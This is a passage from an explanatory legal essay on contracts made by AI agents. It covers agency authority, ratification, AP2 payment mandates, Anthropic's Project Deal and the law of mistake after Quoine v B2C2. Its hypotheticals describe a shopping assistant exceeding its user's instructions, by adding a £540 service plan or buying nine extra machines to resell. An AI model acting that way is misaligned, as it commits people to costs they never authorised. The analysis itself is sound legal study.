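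Courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI by October 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which an American judge allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. But the alleged agent there was the company, not its software. Mara could make a similar argument about her assistant's supplier, which can consent and pay damages, unless the supplier's terms rule this out.

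### What Mara permitted

Under the *Restatement*, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said or done. Mara's assistant has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a judge would probably ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood Mara to want.

Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who tells an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document by 10 a.m. the next day. The postal service charges $75 and a courier charges $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent can choose the courier, because the instruction left the choice of carrier open. But an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

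On this approach, the assistant clearly had authority to buy the £389 machine. It could probably also have paid £10 to have the old machine taken away, since Mara asked it to *replace* the machine and the total would have been only £399.

The plan is harder to fit into Mara's instruction, however one reads the £400. If that was the most she would pay for everything, £929 is far too much. If it was the most that could leave her account on the day, the machine and the first £15 instalment exceed it, at £404. And if the limit applied only to the price of the machine, she set no budget for a service plan because she never asked for one. So the assistant had no actual authority to buy the plan. But if she had said she was tired of paying for repairs and wanted a machine she would never have to worry about, a human assistant might reasonably have thought she wanted some kind of cover, though probably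 not at that price.

In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) discusses a similar purchase, in which a household shopping agent buys an equivalent replacement product and the seller's terms turn it into a recurring subscription. Patel argues that the more discretion users give their agents, the harder it is to say that the users agreed to the exact deal that results. Under agency law, however, broader instructions normally give an agent more power to bind the principal. If Mara had told her assistant to buy whatever it thought best, a judge would find it easier to say that she had authorised the plan, but harder to say that she had agreed to pay £15 a month for three years. Agency law favours the shop here, because a principal who hands over a decision usually has to accept the result.

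### What the shop could assume

Even if Mara didn't permit the plan, she may owe the money if the shop reasonably thought she had. The shop would point out that she connected the assistant to her payment card, and that service plans are commonly sold with appliances. Mara would reply that this plan costs about 40% more than the machine.

The Privy Council held in *East Asia Company v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019) that a party can't rely on apparent authority if it failed to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made. English judges usually find the Privy Council's decisions persuasive. Nobody expects a shop to phone a customer about a £10 removal fee, but a plan that more than doubles the cost of the order seems worth checking with Mara, especially when the shop can send a question to her phone in a few seconds.

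This depends on whether the shop knew it was dealing with an AI agent. If the assistant logged in to Mara's account, the shop saw a customer who chose a machine and a plan. It had no reason to ask about anyone's authority, and a judge would probably treat the order as Mara's own. Mara is in a better position if the assistant identified itself, because the shop then knew that someone had given the assistant instructions, which probably included a budget. Riedl and Desai want suppliers to build such disclosure into their agents so that the other side knows whom it is dealing with, but it would protect users too.

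The shop can't rely on the assistant's message that Mara wants the plan, because the impression of authority has to come from Mara herself. The shop would have a better case if she had bought three appliances through the assistant before and paid for a plan each time. Without that history, apparent authority probably covers the machine and any small extras, but not the plan.

### Using the machine for a month

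Suppose the machine arrives and Mara uses it for a month before she says anything about the plan. The shop could argue that she has ratified the whole order by keeping its benefits.

Mara's use of the machine is weak evidence that she ratified the plan, because she had authorised the machine's purchase and was entitled to use it. But under the *Restatement*, a principal has to ratify the whole of a transaction or none of it, and English law has much the same rule. If the machine and the plan were a single transaction that went beyond her permission, she can't keep the machine and reject the plan. A judge would look at how the shop sold them. If it charged £389 only to customers who also took the plan, they look like one bargain. If it listed the plan separately, with its own price and terms, Mara can keep the machine and refuse the plan, even though both were in the same basket.

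She also can't normally ratify something she doesn't know about. The shop would have good evidence of ratification if she had called out an engineer under the plan, or seen the £15 payments on her bank statement and let them continue. An unopened confirmation email is weaker evidence, though a judge may be less sympathetic to her after a year of payments. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that if customers have a chance to correct an error and choose not to, they have "arguably adopted the transaction as final". That seems fair if the assistant showed Mara the plan and she left it in the basket, but she had no such chance if nobody showed it to her.

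Ratification requires someone who acted, or claimed to act, as an agent, so strictly it does not apply if the assistant is only a tool. A judge would instead ask whether Mara accepted the plan through her own later conduct, and would usually reach the same answer.

### 12,000 transactions and a normal Monday

Ratification is a bigger problem for businesses, which often have goods moving before anyone has looked at the paperwork. In an example from a paper by Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, a misconfigured purchasing agent makes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. The terms include an unwanted indemnity, a clause under which the company covers certain supplier losses. On Monday, staff accept the goods, move the shipments and pay the invoices as usual.

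Hoffman writes that a company that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act has ratified it, including the terms it never saw. Managers who say they didn't know face the problem of willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding knowledge. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) adds that errors repeated across thousands or millions of transactions could lead to class actions. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* argues more broadly that companies should build legal infrastructure now, before courts settle these disputes with doctrines not designed for AI agents. The association, which McCormack runs, provides arbitration and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the scenario is realistic.

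The company may be bound even if it never ratified the contract. It gave the agent broad authority to buy, and indemnity clauses are common in supply contracts. A supplier who had traded with the company for years could reasonably assume that the company's agent was allowed to accept one. In that case, the contract was binding on Saturday night, regardless of what the managers knew on Monday.

If the clause was so unusual that the agent had no apparent authority to accept it, the managers' ignorance becomes a real defence. The *Restatement* protects a principal who ratifies without knowing the material facts, and an indemnity across 12,000 orders is surely material. But a principal who knows they may be missing facts and ratifies without checking isn't protected.

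It seems fairer to look for a specific warning than to rely on the managers' general awareness that they didn't know the terms. In a sense they had that awareness, because the company used the agent so that nobody would have to read 12,000 sets of terms. But if that were enough, every business that automated its purchasing would ratify everything its software did, and the knowledge requirement would mean very little. If the agent had traded on the company's standard terms for fifty weekends without trouble, managers could reasonably assume that it had done so again. The defence should fail, however, if a dashboard had flagged thousands of non-standard clauses and nobody opened the report.

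The company should not be treated as knowing about the clause just because its agent recorded it in a log that no person has read. The suppliers might argue otherwise, since the law often treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. But courts are generally reluctant to do this when the agent has exceeded its authority, because the principal would then "know" about every unauthorised act the moment it happened.

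The defence also weakens as the week goes on. Suppose a supplier mentions the indemnity in an email on Wednesday. The company may not have ratified the orders it accepted on Monday and Tuesday, but if it keeps taking deliveries on Thursday, it does so knowing about the indemnity, at least for that supplier. It can't keep the goods and strike out the clause. It would have to return the goods or negotiate, and if it has already used them, it would probably owe a reasonable price. A company with hundreds of suppliers may benefit more from a good search tool for its own contracts than from this defence.

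### Mandates

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the seller could see what the user had permitted. Payment companies are trying to make this possible with signed digital mandates.

Google announced one system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which sets out the current version, describes two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each has an "open" form, which records the user's instructions, and a "closed" form, which records a particular basket. Earlier versions used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

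| Record | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted shops and products | The user, or the agent's supplier | The shop |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The final basket, as signed by the shop | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on amounts, payees, payment methods, dates and repeat payments | The user, or the agent's supplier | The wallet or card provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |
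| Closed Payment Mandate | The exact amount, payee and payment method | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies |

To leave the shopping to her assistant, Mara would first tell it what she wanted, and it would repeat back the request as it understood it. It would then draft the two open mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code rather than a language model, would show her the mandates, and she would approve them with a fingerprint or similar check. The signed mandates name the assistant's own digital key so that nobody else can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

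The assistant then shops without her. Once it fills a basket, the shop signs a record of the items and prices. The assistant signs the closed mandates, which contain a hash of the shop's record (a short code that changes if anyone alters it). Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into a wider shopping protocol, the assistant's side signs the full checkout details together with the shop's signature. Neither party can later swap in a different version.

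Finally, the shop checks the signatures, the hash and every limit in the open Checkout Mandate. The payment companies do the same with the Payment Mandate. If any check fails, they return an error and the purchase stops. The shop can also ask Mara to confirm the purchase herself, for example if she hasn't asked for a specific product. Because asking her is now so easy, a shop that has doubts and doesn't ask will find it harder to argue that it reasonably assumed she had agreed.

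Whether this would have stopped the service plan depends on which limits Mara signed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a limit called "line items", which lists acceptable products and quantities. If Mara had approved one washing machine from a list of five models, a basket containing a machine and a service plan would fail, because the plan isn't on the list.

A limit on the amount might not work as well, because the "amount range" limit applies to each payment separately. With a maximum of £400, the £389 payment would pass, and so would each monthly £15 if the mandate allowed monthly payments. Mara would need the separate "budget" limit, which adds up everything the agent has spent. With a budget of £400, the first instalment would take the total to £404 and fail. Most people would call both "a £400 limit", and an assistant could easily pick the wrong one.

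The shop may also never see the £400 limit. It receives the Checkout Mandate, while the limits on payment go to the payment companies. This protects privacy and stops the assistant from revealing the most Mara will pay. But a limit the shop can't see gives it no reason to doubt the assistant's authority, unless a court treats the shop as knowing what its payment processor knows.

### What a mandate can't prove

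A valid set of mandates is strong evidence that someone approved certain limits, that the assistant chose a certain basket, and that the basket met those limits. It is much better evidence than a chat log, which anyone could edit. But AP2 can't quite achieve its goal of proving the user's intent in a way that nobody can later deny.

The signature may not be Mara's, because AP2 allows a supplier to sign the open mandates with its own key if the shop and payment companies trust that supplier. The record then shows that the supplier vouches for Mara's approval. Agency law does not let agents create their own authority by vouching for themselves, and the supplier comes close to doing that here. The shop would also need evidence from Mara, such as the agreement in which she allowed the supplier to sign for her.

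Vague instructions are a more basic problem. In one of AP2's own examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A computer can check the price, but it can't check whether row 30 is "close" unless someone has turned that word into a rule about rows. Developers can add new kinds of limits, but they must specify exactly how to evaluate each one. Under AP2, the shopping agent translates the user's request into limits a computer can test before she signs. If the agent misunderstands her and she approves its summary without reading it closely, every later check will compare the purchase with the mistaken version of her request.

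Under the *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP)* (2026), a proposal posted through the internet standards body IETF, proof that an agent took certain actions does not show that those actions satisfied the user's mandate. The protocol separates disputes that software can settle by checking signatures from disputes about meaning, which need acceptance criteria that the parties fixed in advance. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, so it has no official standing yet. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority or who is responsible for what it did.

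The AP2 specification describes the mandates as evidence for disputes but leaves the procedure for resolving those disputes outside its scope. It also assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a possible attacker and has ordinary code do the checking.

Lawyers' advice to companies follows from the same limits. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) recommends that payment providers and merchants specify the type of transaction, the amount, the permitted sellers, the timing, and how much discretion the agent has over anything the user didn't mention. It warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough of a record. The advice about discretion is probably the most useful for someone like Mara. Asking her beforehand, "May I add extras such as warranties or service plans?" would have prevented her dispute.

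### Limits that businesses agree in advance

Two businesses that trade regularly can go further and agree on what happens when an agent exceeds its limits. The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model rules for legislators and others, is preparing terms for this with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the seventh version, published on 28 May as a working draft that ELI's governing bodies had not approved. It covers only dealings between businesses. The companies could put the terms in a framework agreement, or an online marketplace could include them in its rules.

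Under the draft, the parties first decide which systems their agreement covers. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. Each party then promises that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. By default, a party bears the legal effects of its own system's actions, but the draft offers several exceptions for an "unexpected outcome" and three definitions of that phrase.

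The choice of definition would have mattered a great deal to Hoffman's company. Suppose the company and a supplier had agreed that their agents could trade only on terms without indemnities. Under the first definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the contract, so the company could object to the indemnity clause. Under the second, the test is what the parties could reasonably expect, and the supplier might argue that indemnities are common in the trade. The third covers only deviations from the settings the user gave the system. It would probably not help the company, whose agent accepted the clause because a person had got those settings wrong.

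Even if the company escaped the clause, it would have broken its promise to set up the agent correctly and might owe the supplier damages. This seems sensible, because the supplier doesn't get an indemnity that the contract ruled out but can recover what it lost because of the company's mistake.

The draft also has four options for dealing with an unexpected outcome. In the first, the company is not bound by it. In the second, the company has to notify the supplier promptly, and the two may agree to set the outcome aside. That gives the company little protection, since the supplier can say no. In the third, the company isn't bound but must give prompt notice, and it can choose to accept the outcome. In the fourth, the company loses the right to object if it doesn't give notice in time.

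The last option is probably the best for high-volume trading because it gives both sides a clear answer, while the third leaves open what happens if the company says nothing. But "promptly" could bring back the argument about what the managers knew. If the time runs from when someone discovers the clause, a company that never checks could object months later. The parties would do better to set a fixed period, such as two working days from the order.

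### Project Deal

An experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how well AI agents can trade for people who have agreed in advance to accept the results. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each had a budget of $100, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

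The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking anything with the people they represented. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and told nobody which version was real until the end. Across the four versions, the agents made 782 deals. The employees handed over their belongings for 186 of them, and the other 596 had no effect, although the agents had negotiated them in the same way. The agents' words alone committed nobody, and the 186 deals took effect because the organisers had promised that participants would get to carry out the exchanges in the real version. That fits the idea that people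 can choose to be held to a program's output, which also underlies framework agreements.

The experiment provides less evidence about strangers because the participants were volunteers and colleagues, their employer supplied the money, and the median price was $12. Anthropic also stresses that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Some of the purchases went wrong even though the agents stayed within their users' permission. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another employee, Mikaela, had told her agent it could buy a gift for itself for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. No mandate would have stopped either purchase.

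The quality of the agent also affected prices. In two of the versions, some participants had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less. In one case, it sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results. So a user can lose money because of a weak agent that stays within its authority, and the rules on authority offer no remedy.

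One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, something that wasn't for sale. It and a colleague's agent agreed to this after a long discussion in which one of them claimed to have just moved into a new home. The organisers had promised only an exchange of goods, but both employees kept the appointment.

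## When can the user escape a deal the agent made by mistake?

Suppose Mara gets a confirmation email for ten washing machines at £389 each, £3,890 in total. She had set a limit of £400, so the rules on authority may release her from the order. But if the assistant logged in to her account and the order counts as her own, she would have to argue that it was a mistake.

Her chances depend partly on what went wrong:

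- Mara may have typed "10 machines" when she meant one.
- She may have typed "washing machine for flat 10, up to £400", and the assistant read the flat number as a quantity and the £400 as a limit on each machine.
- A fault on the shop's website may have changed an order for one machine into an order for ten.
- Nothing may have malfunctioned. The assistant may have noticed that the same model sells for £450 elsewhere and bought nine extra machines for Mara to resell, which is something software built to save people money might do.

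An attacker could also have tricked the assistant into placing the order, but that raises separate questions. As a consumer, Mara may have other ways to escape the deal, such as a right to cancel online purchases or the rule in article 22 of the European Law Institute's rules on digital assistants. The law of mistake applies to everyone, including businesses without such rights.

### Mistakes the other side knows about

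The law usually holds people to contracts they make by mistake. If Mara buys a machine because she wrongly thinks it is quiet, she is still bound by the purchase. A unilateral mistake, which only one party makes, can undo a contract if the other party knew about it or, in some legal systems, should have known. The mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract, such as the price or the quantity, not just a reason for wanting the deal.

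In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English case, the sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, and the parties had done the same in their earlier discussions. The sellers won because the buyer could not reasonably have believed that they meant the offer. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a website in Singapore advertised laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered more than a thousand of them, and the court held that there was no contract because each buyer had known the price was wrong.

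Judges in Singapore can apply two versions of the rule. At common law, the contract is void, meaning it never existed, if the other party knew about the mistake or deliberately avoided finding out. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules that English judges developed alongside the common law, a court can cancel the contract if the other party should have known about the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. English courts probably do not apply the equitable version when only one party is mistaken.

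These rules work well when a person reads an offer before accepting it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, computer programs made the disputed trades around midnight, when nobody was watching.

### A password change at Quoine

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it. A market-maker is a dealer that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, so that customers always have someone to trade with. Quoine's "Quoter Program" set its offers using prices from other exchanges.

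On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several important systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the alert that should have reported the failure was off.

Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders. By 19 April, so few were left that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as possibly unable to repay the Ethereum they had borrowed from Quoine. As programmed, it then bought Ethereum on their behalf at the best available price.

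That price came from B2C2, a trading company incorporated in England and Wales. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software, which normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen knew that there might one day be no orders, which would stop the software from working, so he had given it a fallback "deep price" of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

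The programs made 13 trades at or just below the deep price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 gave up about 309 Ethereum, worth some 12 Bitcoin at the market rate, and received 3,092 Bitcoin. The customers did not have most of this Bitcoin in their accounts. Pulsar had about 13.5 Bitcoin, but the exchange had no check to prevent the sale of some 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine's support team about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the Bitcoin. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms stated that an order was "irreversible" once it had gone through.

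Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website, under which it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this was not part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling customers that their terms had changed. They also refused to read an unwritten right to cancel into terms that contradicted it. Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken.

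The trial judge rejected this argument, and so did four of the five appeal judges. The appeal court overturned his separate finding that Quoine had held the Bitcoin on trust for B2C2. B2C2 could claim damages but not the Bitcoin itself, because its value had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine hand it over.

### The programmer's knowledge

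Quoine argued that if the traders had met face to face on the floor of an exchange, B2C2 would have realised at once that nobody would knowingly pay 10 Bitcoin. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, called this comparison "wholly artificial" because the traders had chosen to deal through software without seeing each trade first and had not reserved a right to review the results.

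The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. B2C2's software could do only what Boonen had told it to, so Boonen's state of mind was the best evidence of B2C2's. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the deep price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake.

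They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until each trade. A programmer who learns of a fault and leaves the software running to profit from it would therefore not be protected. Menon wrote that "programmers are not expected to be prophets," so it is enough for the programmer to have had that type of mistake in mind, even without foreseeing the exact one.

Quoine's defence still failed, partly because the majority thought the customers had not been mistaken about a term. The exchange had placed orders for them at the best available price, and they got that price. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Menon compared them to the claimant in *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case in which an employee settled a shipping claim after getting the date of unloading wrong. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement stood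 because the date was not one of its terms.

Even if there was a mistake about a term, Boonen did not know of it. He had chosen the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in very unusual events. He had also lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. His email showed only what he knew the next morning, and the majority did not think it read like the reaction of someone whose trap had worked. They accepted that his choice of price was opportunistic but did not find it unconscionable.

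Oddly, this reasoning protected Boonen partly because he had not thought much about why anyone would pay his price. A more thorough programmer who had listed the possible causes and found that nearly all were somebody's error would have been in a weaker position. The rule that a programmer "should have known" is meant to prevent this, but it did not here.

The majority's best argument is that the traders chose to rely on software. *Contract Law and Technological Disruption* (Brownsword and DiMatteo, 2025), a critique of the case, also treats that choice as the central point. People who trade through software can usually make far more deals than they could by hand, so it is fair for them to accept some bad ones. But it is less clear that they accept a deal at 250 times the market rate, which neither side wanted or expected.

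### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, was the fifth judge. He agreed that the customers had not been mistaken about a term in the usual sense, so he would not have treated the contracts as void at common law. But he thought equity was flexible enough to let the court undo them if any reasonable trader, on learning of the trades and the state of the market, would have thought a fundamental error was the only possible explanation.

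Mance's criticism of the majority's test is convincing. To satisfy that test, Quoine had to show either that Boonen had foreseen this particular accident, which was impossible, or that a trade at 10 Bitcoin could only ever happen by mistake. The state of the market on the day is usually the most important evidence of whether a buyer of hare skins knew that the price was wrong. The majority's test leaves this evidence out, because when Boonen wrote the program he could not have known what the market would look like on 19 April. But the following morning he could check the prices on 15 exchanges and see that nothing had happened to explain the trades.

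Mance thought it was unconscionable to keep the money after that. He also thought Quoine's carelessness should not decide the case, pointing out that the same legal question would arise if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program.

One worry about Mance's approach is that automated trades quickly become hard to undo. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the Bitcoin it had received. Mance answered that a court of equity can choose whether to cancel a contract, and can refuse if cancelling it would harm an innocent third party. B2C2 had not argued that its sales prevented the court from cancelling the trades.

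The other worry is uncertainty. Nobody needs to argue about what a reasonable trader would think of a price 250 times the market rate, but they would argue a lot about one that was twice the market rate, and a trader would not know for months whether the deal would stand. Mance's test avoids much of this problem because it applies only when error is the sole plausible explanation. It seems better than the majority's test for extreme cases, and it also does not depend on finding a programmer.

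### When nobody chose the output

The trial judge expected that the law would have to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* (Tan, 2022) explains why the programmer test is hard to apply to AI. In conventional software, a programmer decides each step. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI models, combines its inputs using numerical weights learned from data, and even its developers may be unable to explain the output.

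Tan describes a network as non-deterministic only if it continues to adjust its weights after release. Mara's assistant might not qualify, because suppliers commonly fix a model's weights before people use it. Even then, the programmer test would be no easier to apply. A lawyer could ask Boonen why he typed the number 10 into his program, but nobody at an AI company typed in an order for ten washing machines. The lack of foresight is a bigger problem than the randomness, because even if the assistant always responded to the same message in the same way, no engineer could have predicted what it would do with this one.

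It is also hard to say who the programmer is. Suppose the shop's AI sales agent accepted the order. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent, and a manager at the shop wrote a page of instructions in plain English. The engineers know that AI models and their users make mistakes, but a mistake is possible in any order. None of them believes that only a mistaken customer would buy ten machines. If courts applied the majority's test literally, a business could almost never lose a deal that its AI agent had accepted. Tan wants to stop businesses from relying on the opacity of their systems in this way, and considers whether courts should broaden what counts as constructive knowledge and unconscionable conduct.

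A court could ask what the person who deployed the agent knew. That would be a small step from the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision, because the majority already counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". If the shop's manager had read twenty complaints about accidental bulk orders and changed nothing, the shop could hardly claim that it did not know about the problem. But a manager who never reads complaints would not know about it, and shops use AI sales agents so that managers do not have to follow each sale.

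The law could also treat the business as knowing whatever its system detected. Suppose the shop's software had flagged Mara's order as a probable error, and the sales agent accepted it anyway. Gervais and Nay argue that the law can give legal effect to what AI agents do without treating them as persons, and treating the shop as knowing about the error would be a fairly modest application of that idea. This approach would work best when the system made a definite record at the time, such as a warning or a risk score.

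Mance's reasonable observer test doesn't require evidence of what anybody knew, but a court would still have to decide which facts the observer could see. If the observer could see Mara's private messages to her assistant, every misread instruction would be an obvious mistake, and shops could rely on very little. It would be fairer to limit the observer to the information available to the shop, such as the address, the customer's previous orders and the usual size of an order. That would protect users from deals that look wrong based on that information, and shops from errors they couldn't have spotted.

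### Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting contains a similar rule. A counterparty may not rely on an automated system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

A user can escape the deal only if she could not reasonably have foreseen it and the other party knew, or had reason to suspect, that she had not. A shop that had no reason to suspect anything can therefore hold Mara to the order, however strangely her assistant behaved. The shop can also hold her to it if she should have seen the order coming, even if the shop realised she had not.

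The article is an exception to the principle that people who use automated systems in their trade bear the risk of what those systems do. A judge would consider what a person in the user's position could have expected when the system acted, given the type of transaction, the customs of the trade and the parties' earlier dealings. The supplier's information about how the system works may also be relevant, though UNCITRAL accepts that users may not understand it. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. An assistant's paying £395 for a machine available elsewhere for £389 would fall far short of that description.

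Article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. It also covers systems that work as their designers intended, so it would apply if the assistant had bought nine extra machines to resell. It does not cover typing errors by a person. UNCITRAL leaves those to article 14 of its 2005 convention on electronic contracts, but that article covers people who mistype when dealing with the *other* party's system. If Mara types "10 machines" to her own assistant, neither article seems to cover her mistake.

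The drafters made article 8 optional because some of them thought it was unnecessary and might do harm by interfering with a country's existing rules on mistake. The parties to a contract can also agree that the article will not apply, and an exchange can keep its own rules for reversing erroneous trades.

The article would not clearly have settled the dispute over Quoine's trades. The customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but it is unclear whether B2C2 should have known that. UNCITRAL's guide refers to what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. A reasonable trader watching the screen would have known immediately, but one who was asleep while the software ran would not. So Mance and the majority could each have cited the guide in support.

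### Section 10 of UETA

Under section 10 of UETA, the American statute on electronic transactions, an individual can sometimes undo an electronic transaction without showing that the other side knew about the error. In the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2000), the individual must promptly tell the other party that there was an error and that they did not intend to be bound, and must take reasonable steps to return whatever they received. They lose the right if they have used the goods or benefited from them in any way. Businesses cannot exclude the rule in their terms.

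The rule applies only if the individual made the error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", and that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The drafters were thinking of someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website. A human seller might have questioned the number, but a website could accept it and start shipping before the buyer noticed. The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add a confirmation screen. The rule doesn't apply to sellers that have one, which is one reason it rarely helps people who shop on modern websites.

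Stanford Law School reads section 10 as a way for users to reverse transactions by their own AI agents. That would be useful, because an agent can easily commit its user to something by filling a gap in its instructions. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which covers errors a person makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Mara makes no such error when her own assistant misreads her message. The drafters also wrote in their official comments that the rule covers only errors by individuals. They called an electronic agent's error a "system error" and left it mainly to the general law of mistake. So section 10 may protect Mara if she tells the shop's AI sales agent the wrong number, but not if her own assistant does.

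A less well-known part of the section, which covers errors by machines as well as people, may be more useful for AI agents. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can escape a transmission error that the procedure would have caught. The drafters reasoned that the party who ignored the procedure was in the best position to avoid the problem.

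Signed digital mandates could perhaps serve as such a procedure. Suppose Mara and the shop had agreed to use them, and hers allowed one washing machine. If the shop accepted an order for ten without checking the mandate, she would have a good argument that she could avoid the order. She would only have to prove that the check would have caught the error, not what anyone at the shop knew.

### Ten machines for two different buyers

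Suppose the assistant misread "flat 10", and Mara finds the automatic confirmation email the next morning. She should first check whether there is a contract yet. If the shop accepts orders only when it dispatches the goods, as some do, she can withdraw the order before the machines leave the warehouse. If the email was an acceptance, she has to rely on one of the rules about mistakes.

In a second version of this case, the only change is that the buyer is a landlord who has ordered ten or twelve machines at a time from this shop for years. This time the landlord wanted one machine for flat 10, and the assistant made the same error.

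| Test | Mara | The landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's knowledge (*Quoine* majority) | Must pay | Must pay |
| Knowledge of whoever deployed the shop's system | Must pay, unless the shop knew of similar errors | Must pay |
| Reasonable observer (Lord Mance) | Can probably cancel | Must pay |
| UNCITRAL article 8 | Shop probably can't rely on the order | Must pay |
| UETA section 10, individual's error | No help | No help |

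The programmer test has the same result for both buyers because it doesn't depend on who they are. Whoever wrote the shop's checkout software presumably knew that landlords and builders sometimes buy ten machines, so they could not have thought that an order for ten must be a mistake. Mara's best hope under this test is that an employee noticed the error before the contract was made, but if the confirmation was automatic, the employee would have had about a second to notice it.

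Mance's test and article 8 are better for Mara because they take account of what the shop could see. It was dealing with a private customer who lived in a block of flats and had perhaps asked it to take away one old machine. A sensible retailer would have asked her whether she really wanted ten. But she is not certain to win, especially under Mance's test, because the price was normal and a customer might really want ten machines, for example to give to a housing charity.

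The landlord fails these tests even though the assistant made the same error. He could not reasonably have expected the assistant to buy ten machines for one flat, so he may satisfy the first part of article 8. But the shop saw a regular customer place a routine order and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

UETA section 10 does not help either buyer, because each buyer's own agent made the error. If they had typed "10" themselves on a shop's website with no confirmation screen, Mara could send the machines back, and so could the landlord if he or she was trading as an individual and not through a company. Either could lose that right by running a single wash. The landlord's history of bulk orders would make no difference, because the right does not depend on what the seller knew.

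These answers also depend on what caused the error. If the shop's website had changed a one into a ten, neither buyer would have offered to buy ten machines, and the shop could not hold either of them to its own system's error. To prove this, they would need a record of what the assistant sent. If the assistant had instead bought nine machines to resell, Mara would face an extra problem under the majority's reasoning. The shop could say that she was mistaken only about how her assistant would behave, not about the quantity in the contract, much as Quoine's customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave. Article 8 avoids that argument because its test is what she could have expected, not whether she was mistaken about a term.

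### Should careless instructions count against the user?

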